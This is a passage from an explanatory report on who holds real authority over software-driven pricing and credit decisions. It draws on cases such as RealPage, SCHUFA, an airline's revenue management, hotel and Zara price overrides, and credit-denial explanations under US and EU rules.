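Suppose the software recommends $2,100 and the manager enters $2,000 instead. The software then adds $40 for a view and, because many leases already end twelve months from now, $60 for a twelve-month lease. The renter would pay $2,040 on a thirteen-month lease but $2,100 on a twelve-month lease, which is the amount the manager rejected. If the landlord has turned on "market seasonality," a setting RealPage strongly recommended, the adjustment for lease endings also depends on how many apartments competitors will have available.

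The landlord has some control over these prices. It can leave market seasonality off, and according to RealPage's 2022 document, some landlords negotiate below the published prices. But RealPage encouraged landlords not to negotiate, and those who used its advisory service agreed to quote only the software's prices. The number of prices also makes review impractical. A floor plan with 10 empty apartments, 12 possible lease lengths and 30 possible move-in dates has 3,600 prices, only one of which the manager entered.

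This landlord has authority over the general level of its rents but very little over the differences between them. Whether a firm defers must therefore be judged separately for each decision, because the answer for the decision that staff review each morning may not hold for those that follow from it. The landlord is deferring on individual prices if its staff could change them but don't. If staff have no practical way to change them, the landlord has automated them. An acceptance rate covers neither case, because the manager never receives a recommendation about individual prices.

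### When a credit score is the decision

In the other difficult case, one company calculates a credit score and another lends. SCHUFA, the main German credit bureau, scores people on how likely they are to repay and sells the scores to banks and other firms. After receiving information from SCHUFA about a woman whom the court papers call OQ, a bank refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some data she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in general terms how it calculated scores. It declined to reveal which facts it had used or how it had weighted them, saying these were trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

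European data protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right might apply if SCHUFA had made the decision, since a computer had produced the score, but it might not if the bank had made it with an employee involved. An administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the EU's Court of Justice whether producing the score counted as making the decision.

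The Court of Justice ruled on December 7, 2023 that calculating a credit score is an automated decision if the firm that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases when the score was low. SCHUFA relied on the bank's formal authority to decide, which the bank undoubtedly had, but the Court looked at what banks did with the score, which is close to asking who had real authority. The American settlement with RealPage instead protects users' ability to refuse a recommendation and does not address how often they do so.

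The Court set no figure for "draws strongly", so the problems of measuring acceptance apply here too. If a bank's loan officers refuse 95% of low scorers, they may be following the score, or they may be reading each file and agreeing with it. They may also defer more to low scores than to high ones. A low score nearly always ended an application, according to the Wiesbaden court, but a bank could still turn down someone with a good score for other reasons. A single rate of agreement for all applications would hide this difference.

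SCHUFA ranked the applicants, but each bank chose its own cut-off, so SCHUFA controlled only part of the outcome. The landlord who overrides every recommendation shares authority with the software in much the same way, setting the general level of rents while the software sets the differences between them.

The Court was also concerned that applicants might get no explanation for a refusal. If only the bank's step counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give the applicant the explanation of its reasoning that the law requires for automated decisions. The bank could not give one either, because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

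## Why nobody in the firm could fully explain the output

Secrecy like SCHUFA's can prevent a firm from explaining a decision, but even a firm that can read every line of its own software may be unable to say why the software produced a particular price or refusal.

### Four sources of opacity

In cases of secrecy, the supplier knows how its system works but does not tell the firm that uses it. Freddie Mac, for example, kept the rules in its underwriting software proprietary. US bank regulators treat this as normal. In its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may never receive the code, data or method behind a model it buys.

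Even if the supplier published everything, technical complexity would still make the output hard to explain. A machine-learning credit model may combine hundreds of facts so that the effect of each depends on the others. An engineer can repeat the calculation exactly and still have no explanation much shorter than the calculation.

When a firm divides the work among departments, each person can explain only part of the output. If one department sets the fares and another forecasts demand, the price depends on both, and an employee who knows only one of the inputs cannot say why the price changed. This can happen even when the formula that combines the inputs is simple.

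The last source of opacity is that firms have no record of what would have happened if the software had decided differently. An analyst may know exactly why the software raised a fare but not whether the increase earned any money. Strictly speaking, this is ignorance about a decision's effects rather than its causes, but it makes the other kinds of opacity harder to fix because staff cannot test a doubtful explanation against results.

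Each source of opacity needs its own remedy. A contract can end secrecy, and a simpler model can reduce complexity. Where work is divided, the firm needs someone who can see across departments, and where the record is missing, it needs to run an experiment. A firm that attributes all the opacity to secrecy could buy the source code and learn very little from it.

### An airline with old and simple code

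Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues (2021), in *Organizational Structure and Pricing*, probably saw more of a large US airline's pricing than any of its employees did. The airline, which remains anonymous, gave them its pricing code and two years of bookings, fares, seat allocations, demand forecasts and website searches. The data cover nearly 300,000 flights on 470 domestic routes.

The record of edits to this airline's code showed that it had hardly changed in 25 years, despite airlines' reputation for very sophisticated pricing. A summary of the journal version, *Organizational Structure and Pricing* (2024), identifies the method as a form of Expected Marginal Seat Revenue, which Belobaba developed in the 1980s.

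The code simplifies the problem heavily. It divides time into today and everything after today, and it calculates how many seats to protect as if the number were final, although it recalculates every day. It also prices each flight separately, even though a passenger who finds the 9 a.m. flight too expensive may well take the same airline's 11 a.m. flight. The calculation doesn't include competitors' prices either.

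Yet airlines do match each other's fares, and how they do it shows how they divide the work. A network planning department decides where to fly and how many seats to offer. A pricing department lists the possible fares for each route, with conditions such as purchase 14 days ahead. A revenue management department forecasts demand. The software then calculates how many seats to sell at each fare.

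If a competitor offers a $50 fare, an airline's pricing department can file one too, but the software will sell tickets at that price only if the revenue management department's forecast leaves seats to spare. If the forecast is for a busy flight, no $50 ticket appears, and the employee who filed the fare will not find the reason in the pricing department's work.

Hortaçsu and colleagues found from job advertisements that all the major US airlines divide the work this way, as do hotels, cruise lines and car rental firms. The division is partly practical. Even on the smallest flights in the sample, the software made more than 1.5 million seat allocations, and choosing fares and allocations together would mean comparing more than 10<sup>1000</sup> combinations. The reservation systems that airlines share also limit how many fares a menu can hold. The gaps between fares are sometimes more than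 $100, as Walsh (2023) explains in *Researchers peer into the black box of airline pricing*, an account from the University of California, Berkeley. When the airline wants to charge $100 more, it does so only about 20% of the time, because the menu has no fare at that price.

### Forecasts that were wrong on purpose

According to the demand models of the airline's revenue management department, the lowest fare on the menu was too low in 98% of the sample, meaning that raising it would have increased revenue even before counting the value of the seats saved. Suppose 50 people would buy at $100 and 45 would buy at $120. The higher fare brings in $5,400 instead of $5,000 and leaves five more seats to sell. Natan told Walsh that the pricing team chose its menus without using the airline's demand predictions.

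An ideal optimizer would ignore a fare if a higher one would earn more, but this software offered the lowest fare on the menu when a flight had plenty of empty seats.

Revenue management analysts knew about the problem but had no authority over the menu, so they inflated the forecasts, which they did control. In the earlier example of Littlewood's rule, with fares of $400 and $160 and average high-fare demand of 50, the airline held 55 seats. If an analyst raises the forecast by 15%, to 57.5, without changing the spread of demand, the airline holds 62. Fewer cheap seats go on sale and the average fare rises.

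Hortaçsu and colleagues found that all the analysts inflated their forecasts. Forecasts exceeded actual demand by 15% on average, with the excess falling from nearly 25% about three months before departure to 8% close to departure. The inflation seems to have worked much as the analysts intended. Judged by the department's own models, 38% of flights were priced too low at the fares passengers saw, compared with 98% if the software had always offered the lowest fare.

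These numbers come from the January 2023 revision of the working paper. They are consistent with public accounts of the version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2024. Walsh reports that inflated forecasts cut the number of underpriced tickets by roughly 60%, and according to the journal summary, the airline persistently forecast too much demand.

Suppose a senior manager at this airline had asked why a ticket cost $163. The pricing department could have explained why $163 was one of the available fares. Revenue management could have explained its forecast, and an engineer could have shown how the code combined the two. Together, these answers would still have misled a manager who assumed the forecast was only a prediction, because it was also a way to get around another department's fares.

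### Why correcting one department did not pay

An outside consultant with access to the airline's data would quickly notice two apparent mistakes, the low fares and the high forecasts, and would probably recommend correcting both. Hortaçsu and colleagues simulated each correction separately on 39 routes where only that airline flew nonstop. They used the airline's real code and their own estimates of how passengers choose between flights.

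In the first simulation, the pricing department removed every fare that the revenue management department's models marked as too low. Revenue fell by 5% and ticket sales by 24%. Removing the fares made the fare menu agree with the models' forecasts, but those forecasts were wrong because they ignored passengers' other options and analysts had already inflated them.

In the second, the menus stayed the same and the revenue management department scaled its forecasts up or down. Reducing the inflation in the forecasts lowered revenue. Increasing it, even by more than 50%, raised revenue by less than 1%. The airline discouraged forecasts that high because it also judged the department on accuracy.

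Each department was therefore doing about as well as it could, given what the other department and the software did. Hortaçsu and colleagues found no sign that the two departments had conflicting incentives. They also simulated an ideal airline that set all its prices as a single decision-maker with accurate information, and it earned 14% more. But no airline could run that calculation across its network, so the 14% is better read as money lost to the difficulty of the problem than as money a reorganization would recover. Business travelers were considerably better off under the actual system than they would have been under the ideal one, while leisure travelers were somewhat worse off.

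The simulations covered only a few of the changes the departments could have made. Both departments might do better if they changed their inputs together, but Hortaçsu and colleagues could not search all the combinations. The simulations also left out an extra procedure the airline used to account for connecting passengers. Still, the study is strong evidence that a firm can run a profitable pricing system for decades without anyone being able to identify the best inputs, even when the code is old, fairly simple and entirely its own.

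### Interventions nobody could evaluate

The economists could estimate what would have happened under other inputs because they built a model of demand and simulated thousands of flights. Analysts rarely have such tools. Another large airline, with more than 6,000 departures a day, let researchers observe it while it replaced its revenue management system. One of them spent three months as an intern analyst and more than a year in the department preparing the change. The researchers also interviewed four analysts with between 2 and 16 years of experience.

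Under the old system, one department set fares and adjusted forecasts, and another adjusted bid prices and the seats on sale. The second department could overrule the first but could not see the details of its forecasts. When analysts in the second department saw a strange bid price, they had to ask colleagues who did not always understand the calculation behind it.

The new arrangement made one group of analysts responsible for markets, including fares and how customers respond to them, and another responsible for individual flights, including the volume of demand. Both groups could now see forecasts and bid prices. Management had wanted the new software to be more transparent, and the analysts looked forward to the change. But some flight analysts complained that they were responsible for a flight's revenue and could not adjust the customer-choice forecasts that helped determine it. Answering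 a question about a single flight might involve a colleague for every market that used it.

The forecasting analysts said it was hard to judge whether a forecast was correct or how the system would react to a change. They could hardly monitor the effect of their own interventions, because they could not know what would have happened without them. If an analyst raises a forecast before a trade fair and the flight earns more than last year, the increase may be due to the analyst's change, the fair or the economy.

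An airline could learn more by randomly choosing some flights to leave alone, but passengers who switch flights can distort the comparison. Suppose an intervention on the 9 a.m. flight pushes ten passengers paying $160 each onto the untouched 11 a.m. flight. This moves $1,600 from the first flight to the second, so comparing them shows a difference of $3,200, although the airline has lost nothing. To avoid this error, the airline would have to randomize whole days or routes, which would give it far fewer cases to compare.

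### Reasons for refusing credit

An airline does not have to explain a fare to a passenger, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a US lender that refuses a credit application to give the applicant the specific main reasons, at least on request. The law firm Goodwin explains in *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons For Taking Adverse Action* (2022) that a lender cannot just cite internal policy or a low score. It must say what lowered the score.

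With a scorecard this looks easy, because the score is a sum. The lender compares the applicant's points for each fact with a typical applicant's and reports the largest shortfalls. But it must first decide who counts as typical. The official commentary on the US regulation allows a comparison with applicants who scored at or just above the cut-off, or with all applicants. Take an invented scorecard with a cut-off of 170:

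| Fact | Refused applicant | Average just above the cut-off | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at current address | 15 | 35 | 35 |
| Card balances relative to limits | 45 | 55 | 70 |
| Missed payments | 70 | 80 | 105 |
| Total | 130 | 170 | 210 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant lost the most points on time at the address. The shortfall there was 20 points, against 10 on each of the other factors. Compared with everyone, the applicant lost the most on missed payments, with a shortfall of 35 points, and the least on time at the address. Both rankings accurately describe the same refusal, but an applicant given the first would try to stay at the same address, while one given the second would try to pay bills on time.

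Machine-learning models are harder to explain because they do not simply add points. One common method uses Shapley values, from game theory. The lender starts with a typical applicant, replaces that applicant's facts one at a time with those of the refused applicant, and records how much each replacement changes the prediction. Each change depends on the order of replacement, so the method averages over all possible orders. The averages add up exactly to the difference between the two applicants' predictions.

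Two models might both estimate a 16% chance of default for an applicant with high card balances and a new job. The lender refuses anyone above 7%, roughly the break-even point in the earlier lending example.

| What the applicant's file shows | Default risk, model A | Default risk, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 4% | 4% |
| High card balances only | 6% | 10% |
| New job only | 6% | 10% |
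| Both | 16% | 16% |

In model A, whichever of the applicant's two problems is counted first, the card balances or the new job, adds 2 percentage points to the risk, and the other adds 10, so each averages 6 across the two orders. In model B, each adds 6 in either order. Both models therefore produce the same explanation, that the card balances and the new job contributed 6 points each. But under model A, paying down the cards would lower the risk from 16% to 6%, and the applicant could get the loan. Under model B, it would lower the risk only to 10%, and the lender would refuse again.

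Another method looks for the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. It would distinguish these two models, and applicants may find the answer more useful. But somebody has to decide whether paying off $2,000 is a smaller change than keeping a job for eight more months. If several changes would work, the lender also has to choose which to mention. And if the lender replaces the model while the applicant is following its advice, that advice may be out of date.

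All these methods describe how a model reached its answer, not whether the answer was justified. If the file contains somebody else's missed payment, a correct explanation will name missed payments, and the applicant can dispute the record. If the model has learned a bad pattern from good records, the explanation will include the pattern but not show that it is bad. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), three researchers in Germany have used mathematics to argue that the most popular explanation methods cannot show applicants whether the decision about them was wrong.

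The reason given for a credit denial can also be accurate without revealing why the model relied on it. The Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices (PYMNTS, *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026). A lender might truthfully cite an applicant's rental history when the model relied on it mainly because it was correlated with race. Finding that out requires a comparison across many applicants, which no individual notice contains.

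### The Apple Card inquiry

The Apple Card, a credit card from Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs, became a well-known example of an unexplained decision in November 2019. David Heinemeier Hansson, a software developer, complained on Twitter that the card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. He said customer service staff could only attribute the difference to the algorithm. Other couples reported similar differences, and New York's Department of Financial Services opened an inquiry into possible discrimination against women.

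In March 2021, the department reported that it had found no evidence of unlawful discrimination in data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. When it asked about the people who had complained, the bank could point to their credit scores, income, existing debts and missed payments. Many couples had assumed that sharing their finances would give them the same terms, but the bank assessed each person's credit separately. The department also criticized the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

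The bank's underwriting specialists could retrieve the reasons when a regulator asked, but the staff who talked to customers could not. The problem was closer to the airline's, in which another department had the explanation, although to customers it looked like a mysterious algorithm. A simpler model would not have helped much if customer service still had no access to its reasons.

US law did little to make lenders explain the credit limits they set, because it mainly requires reasons for refusals. A person who accepts and uses a card with a low limit generally doesn't count as having been refused. The department needed both its own statistical analysis and the bank's explanations of individual limits, because the bank could have had a plausible reason for every limit and still have treated women worse on average.

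### What regulators require in late 2026

US bank regulators have long told banks how to control the risks of their models. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with a shorter version, aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies recommend that independent experts with enough standing to force changes critique each important model, and that banks compare its predictions with what later happens. A bank that uses an outside supplier's model should still learn about its design and check its performance, even if the bank can't see the code.

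The agencies do not require anyone to be able to explain how a model works in theory. The Federal Reserve suggests that measures of interpretability or comparison with other models may sometimes be more practical. The guidance is not binding, and regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

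This guidance covers conventional statistical models and most machine learning, but it excludes generative AI and AI agents. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, addressed those in November 2026 with *Super Intelligence*, a framework for its examiners named after the OCC's current term for AI. *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026) covers credit decisions. It suggests that controls should depend less on technical sophistication than on how much harm a failure could do, how much agency the bank has transferred to the system and how closely people oversee it. A simple program that can move money may need tighter control than an advanced one that only drafts internal documents.

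Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the OCC had ignored the fair-lending risks of algorithms that deny credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). Separate law partly addresses this concern by requiring lenders to give reasons for a refusal, whatever software they use.

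In a May 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) confirmed that using complex algorithms does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) added that lenders could not tick the closest items on the CFPB's sample checklist if those were not the real reasons. The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on May 12, 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. The duty still applies because it comes from the Act and its regulation, but lenders lost an official statement of how it applies to models they cannot easily explain.

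Colorado will go further from January 1, 2027, when banks there will have to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data the AI used to deny them a loan or an account, and let them correct mistakes, as Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Seeing the data would help applicants whose files contain errors, but it would help others less because a list of inputs does not show how much each one mattered.

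In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice followed its SCHUFA ruling with another. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to know "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. According to SmarterArticles, neither handing over the algorithm nor describing every computational step would be enough. The Court was in effect asking for an explanation simpler than the formula but more specific than a general statement, which the methods described above try to provide.

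The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Suppliers must test and document these systems and give lenders enough information to interpret the results. Lenders must assign competent people to oversee the systems. Applicants seriously affected by a decision can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements to as late as December 2027.

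### Whether tested performance is enough

A bank executive could accept all of this and still see little reason to pay for explanations beyond what the law requires. Lenders can compare predictions with repayments, and airlines can count revenue. If a system has outperformed the alternatives over many decisions, a firm may do well to use it even if nobody can explain why it works. Explanations can even do harm if managers keep a bad model or reject a good one because of a plausible story.

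The airline that Hortaçsu and colleagues studied gives this view some support. Nobody there had solved the whole pricing problem, and nobody could have, yet its analysts were inflating forecasts by close to the best available amount, presumably after adjusting them and watching what happened. The airline could not have operated if they had been required to fully understand a price before accepting it.

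But the same case shows why performance alone can mislead. The airline measured forecast accuracy, and by that measure an average error of 15% is a fault. A manager who corrected it would have improved the test result and, if the simulations are right, lost revenue. Although the test was sound in itself, it was the wrong one for forecasts that analysts were also using to offset low fares, and choosing a better one required knowing about that use.

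Lenders see whether the people they accept repay, but they learn nothing comparable about the people they refuse, so they have little way to check whether the cut-off refuses the right people. Good results are also weak evidence of how a system will perform in conditions that the test did not include. An airline executive who knows that the software ignores competitors' prices can expect trouble in a fare war, but good revenue alone would give her no particular reason to worry.

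Tested performance is therefore probably a good enough reason to use a system, as long as the firm can make fair comparisons and conditions resemble those of the test. It is a weaker reason to stop asking how the system works, though the firm may not need to understand much. A new analyst at the airline could avoid an expensive mistake if a colleague mentioned that the forecasts were high on purpose, without having to trace any prices through the code.

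## What human overrides added and what weakened them

A firm that cannot explain its software's output can still let employees overrule it. The argument for this is that employees know things the software does not, act on that knowledge, and improve the firm's results by doing so. Any one of these claims can fail while the others hold. A hotel manager may know that a wedding party is coming but leave the software's price unchanged, or may change it to a worse one.

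### What employees know

Some of what employees know would be hard for software to learn even from a great deal of data. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) works through three situations in which a person can use such knowledge to set a crude limit on an algorithm, without having a better calculation. First, the algorithm may leave out competitors' prices, as the airline's software did, and a simple human rule of matching them can then improve its decisions. Second, it may assume the wrong relationship between price and demand. If a shop lost few customers after a $10 increase, for example, the algorithm may predict the same for every further $10, when in fact most customers leave above $150. Keeping prices within the range that produced the highest past profit prevents this mistake. Third, the data may contain errors, and a person's rough sense of what is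 plausible then limits the damage.

Employees also have an advantage in unusual cases. The dissertation *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing* finds that a model of a salesperson's pricing led to higher profits in most cases, but human judgment was better for uncommon products and unfamiliar clients.

Yet a salesperson's extra knowledge can be worth less than consistent pricing. In the field experiment in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, a company that sells aluminum to other businesses showed each salesperson prices from a model of that salesperson's past decisions. The model had only some of the information the salesperson had. Profits still rose, because the recommendations reduced biases that came and went over time.

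### Nine hotels

*Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023), an unusually detailed study of pricing overrides, estimates how much hotel managers know and estimates that little of it affects the price. The study uses records from a European company that recommends room prices to hundreds of independent hotels. The records cover nine hotels over about 14 months, with nearly 6 million daily observations of recommended and actual prices and about 60,000 bookings. The hotels are family businesses with about 50 rooms each, and their managers spend a small part of the week on pricing.

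The recommended price for a given room and arrival date changed about once a week, and the actual price about once a month. When managers changed a price that had matched the software's, they copied the new recommendation exactly 84% of the time, and 95% of the time when the recommendation had moved by more than 10%. The old price had matched in about a third of the observations. Across all the data, the rates were about 67% and 86%.

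This is the reverse of what Aghion and Tirole's model would suggest, since a manager with limited time should approve small changes and study large ones. To explain it, Garcia and colleagues built a model in which the best price depends on three pieces of information. The software has one of them. The manager can recall another with a moment's attention, such as that the hotel's chef is on leave. The last takes real thought. On seeing a recommendation, the manager can do one of three things:

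- leave the old price alone, which takes no effort;
- give the price some attention and copy the recommendation with one click;
- give it some attention, think further, and enter a different price by hand on another screen.

Managers tend to give the least independent thought to the biggest changes in the recommended price, because these get their attention even on busy days, when they have time only to accept the recommendation with a click. Smaller changes get their attention only on quiet days, when they also have time to work out a price themselves.

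The company that designs the software wants its clients' revenue to rise because it advertises such gains to win new clients. But the effort falls on the manager, so the company would like prices to change more often than the manager finds worthwhile. It can encourage more changes by exaggerating its recommendations. Suppose a room is priced at €100 and the software's information supports a price of €110. A recommendation of €112 is more likely to get the manager's attention than one of €110. If the manager copies it, the price will be €2 too high, judging by the software's information. In the model, losses grow with the square of the error, so the loss from being €2 too high is only a twenty-fifth of the loss from staying €10 too low. The company exaggerates up to the point where the harm from copied prices cancels the benefit of more frequent changes.

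Garcia and colleagues estimate that the recommendations exaggerated price changes by a factor of 1.2 overall, and by about 1.1 to 1.7 at individual hotels. The main evidence is that when managers set a price by hand, they moved it by only about 0.72% for every 1% change in the recommendation, as if allowing for exaggeration. On its own, that figure would imply a factor of 1.39. The estimate is lower because managers bother to set their own price mainly when what they know contradicts the software.

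### What delegation would have changed at the hotels

Garcia and colleagues then compared different ways of setting prices. Their yardstick is the loss a hotel would suffer if it never changed a price at all. If the software set every price without exaggerating, the remaining share of that loss would be

variance in the best price due to the manager's information ÷ total variance in the best price.

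The estimates for the nine hotels together imply that the software had about 31% of the information and the managers about 69%. Full delegation to the software would lose the managers' 69% but still do much better than the existing arrangement, because the managers so rarely used that information.

| Who sets prices | Share of the loss removed, from the lowest hotel to the highest |
|---|---|
| Manager, without recommendations | 0–0.4% |
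| Manager, with recommendations (the existing arrangement) | 0.2–1.6% |
| Software that goes on exaggerating | 3.9–32.7% |
| Software that stops exaggerating | 3.9–35.7% |

The first two rows count the manager's effort as a cost. Without it, the existing arrangement removes 1% to 3% of the loss. About 80% of the gain from delegation comes from changing prices more often, and the rest comes from more honest pricing and less effort.

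These figures are shares of the loss from mispricing, not of revenue. If a hotel that never changed its prices would lose 5% of its possible profit, delegation would recover between 0.2% and 1.8% of profit. No hotel in the study delegated, so the figures come from simulation, and nobody observed the best price. The model treats managers' manual prices as well informed, so it counts their mistakes as knowledge and makes delegation look worse than it is. It also treats every change in the software's recommendation as real information, which makes delegation look better than it is when the software is wrong. The second problem is more serious because Garcia and colleagues had no access to the algorithm.

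The exaggeration is also an inference. Managers might have moved prices by less than the software advised because they were cautious or found its advice erratic. Dropping the assumption that the company exaggerates by the most profitable amount gave similar estimates, but that does not rule out these explanations. The case for delegation depends on the software being reasonably well informed and on managers being slow, not on the exaggeration. The raw data clearly show that managers were slow.

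These percentages do not apply to firms with full-time pricing staff. In the simulations, delegation did worse than the existing arrangement when managers had enough information and could easily act on it.

A hotel could get much of the benefit of speed by accepting small changes automatically and reviewing large ones, as RealPage's software allowed landlords to do. But people would then review only the large changes, which these managers copied 95% of the time.

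Garcia and colleagues suggest that the hotels did not delegate pricing because people tolerate machines' mistakes poorly, and because a company selling recommendations can leave the hotel responsible for bad prices. An experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) supports part of this explanation. Between 45% and 86% of participants adopted a pricing algorithm, depending on the conditions, and more did so when they could override it. Adoption fell as participants gained experience. The right to override may therefore benefit a firm even if its staff use it badly, because without it they might not use the software at all.

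### Airline analysts

Full-time analysts seem to have done much better than the hotel managers. An experiment at US Airways separated the analysts' contribution from that of the revenue management system. Zeni's *The value of analyst interaction with revenue management systems* (2003) puts the analysts' contribution at up to 3% of revenue. That figure is a maximum rather than an average, but it is large compared with the 4% to 6% that Belobaba attributes to flight-by-flight control and overbooking. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues studied analysts' adjustments to forecasts at a US airline in 2007. *Decision biases in revenue management revisited* (Cleophas and Schüetze, 2022) reports that both studies found analysts and algorithms together can outperform a fully automated system.

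Analysts probably made some of this contribution by compensating for faults in the software, as when analysts at another airline inflated forecasts to offset low fares. Franses (2010) notes in *Decomposing bias in expert forecasts* that researchers frequently find experts' forecasts biased yet more accurate than models' forecasts. If part of the analysts' 3% contribution comes from correcting the software's faults, that contribution should shrink as the software improves. An estimate from 2003 is therefore weak evidence about what analysts add today.

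Analysts can also act on preferences the firm does not share. At a cruise line described in Analytics (2011), a magazine for operations researchers, some analysts filled ships early at low prices because they disliked the risk of empty cabins. Others waited too long for high-paying customers, then sailed with empty cabins or held a last-minute sale. Both groups brought in less revenue than they could have. Managers had to approve every price, so the analysts' decisions also reflected how much risk those managers would accept.

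### Clearance sales at Zara

Zara, the Spanish fashion retailer, makes one manager in each country responsible for price cuts during clearance sales. In 2008 it tested software that recommended price cuts to maximize revenue, and clearance revenue in two pilot countries rose by 5.8%. Zara then introduced the software gradually and left the final decision to the country managers. It expected them to follow the recommendations because their bonuses rose with revenue.

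Many Zara managers did not follow the prices their software recommended. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examined pricing during the winter 2010 sales in 56 countries. Managers followed the recommendation 61% of the time where Zara owned the stores and 46% where a franchise company ran them. When they departed from it, they more often set a lower price than a higher one. The median recommendation was to leave a price unchanged, while the median decision was to cut it by almost 20%.

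The managers were largely following their old rule of cutting a price if the stock would otherwise outlast the sale. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each extra week that the stock would last raised the probability that managers departed from the recommendation by 2.3% and the size of the departure by 10.8%. They usually aimed to sell at least 90% of the stock, but a shop can lose revenue by selling everything, just as an airline can by filling its planes.

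Managers also used prices to reduce their own work. Once two groups of products had the same price, Zara's rules required them to share a price for the rest of the sale. Merging groups this way left managers with one fewer price to set each week, but also fewer ways to adjust prices later.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied why managers departed from the recommendations but did not measure how much each departure cost. The evidence that the recommendations were better comes mainly from the pilot. Still, the overrides followed the old rule so closely that private knowledge was probably not the main reason for them. Zara later added expected revenue to the screen, but this had no significant effect on how often managers followed the software. It then added a reference point for judging the revenue figure, and the two changes together raised franchise managers' adherence by 9.5 percentage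 points.

### Sorting good overrides from bad

A firm can allow some overrides and block others. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two field experiments that together covered more than 700,000 products. In the first, the company forecast the profit margin from each human price change and blocked the changes it expected to do badly. Profits rose significantly, according to *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing*, a summary by one of the researchers. Employees had tended to apply the same discount in every market, whereas an algorithm could have varied it.

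The result shows that a firm can identify some bad overrides in advance, but not that the average override loses money, because the first experiment covered only overrides the company expected to fail. Using software to review employees also reverses the usual arrangement and takes away some of their formal authority.

Other evidence on whether the average override helps is mixed. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite research in which departures from a recommendation helped only if they were small, and other research in which only large ones helped. They list the work behind *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), an experiment at a car-parts retailer, among the studies that link departures to worse outcomes.

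Many firms could not do this sorting because they do not keep the necessary records. Reuters Events' *How to forecast more accurately* points out that when an airline analyst overrides a forecast, the system often replaces the old one without saving it. The airline then cannot check which forecast was closer. Counting overrides does not replace that check. In a survey by the consultancy ZS, hotel revenue managers said they overrode about 39% of recommendations, and those at casinos said 67%. ZS's *Are revenue managers spending enough time actually generating revenue?* calls this too often, but the right rate depends on how the overridden prices performed.

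### Overrides that change what the software learns

If the software learns from sales, an override can affect later recommendations as well as today's price. Software that has always charged €100 for a room has no data on demand at €130 until a manager tries that price. But if the manager charges €130 only during conferences, and the software has no record of conferences, it may predict that guests will pay €130 in any week.

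Chen, Cohen and colleagues found that people and an algorithm together can outperform either alone, according to *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a summary by CRA, the consultancy where Cohen works. This happens only if the human judgment differs enough from the algorithm's to add information and is not so biased that it distorts the algorithm's estimates. Early overrides are valuable mainly for what the algorithm learns from them, and later ones when they correct its errors. By this reasoning, managers who copy most recommendations give the software little new information, and managers who follow an old rule of thumb may bias its estimates.

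When pricing software learns from experience, it is also harder to tell who earned the money. *Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* (2026) considers software that learns by trial and error while a person approves each price, and examines whether the person or the algorithm should get the credit when an overridden price does well. It also proves that a firm can use its old pricing records to give such software a starting point without statistical corrections, provided that people keep approving prices in the same way. That condition would fail if managers approved prices differently because they had grown busier or more trusting.

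### Overriding a credit score

Lenders call it a low-side override when they approve an applicant who scores below the cut-off, and a high-side override when they refuse one who scores above it.

A lender can check low-side overrides against repayments. Suppose loan officers approve 200 applicants whose scores imply a 10% risk of default. If 20 of them default, as the score predicts, the lender loses $26,000, using the earlier figures of a $300 gain on each repaid loan and a $4,000 loss on each default. If only 8 default, the lender earns $25,600, and the officers probably know something that the score leaves out. The lender can't check high-side overrides this way because they produce no loans.

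Regulators worried more about unequal treatment than about profits. Two applicants might both score 600, below a cut-off of 620, because each fell behind on payments during an illness. A loan officer might ask one of them what happened and approve the loan, but refuse the other without asking. If officers ask white applicants more often than Black applicants, the bank is treating people differently by race, even if no one intends it. The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003), a collection of statements from lenders, researchers and advocates, warned that inconsistent use of either kind of override could amount to illegal discrimination. The Deposit Guaranty settlement had already shown that this risk was real, since it concerned overrides that favored white applicants.

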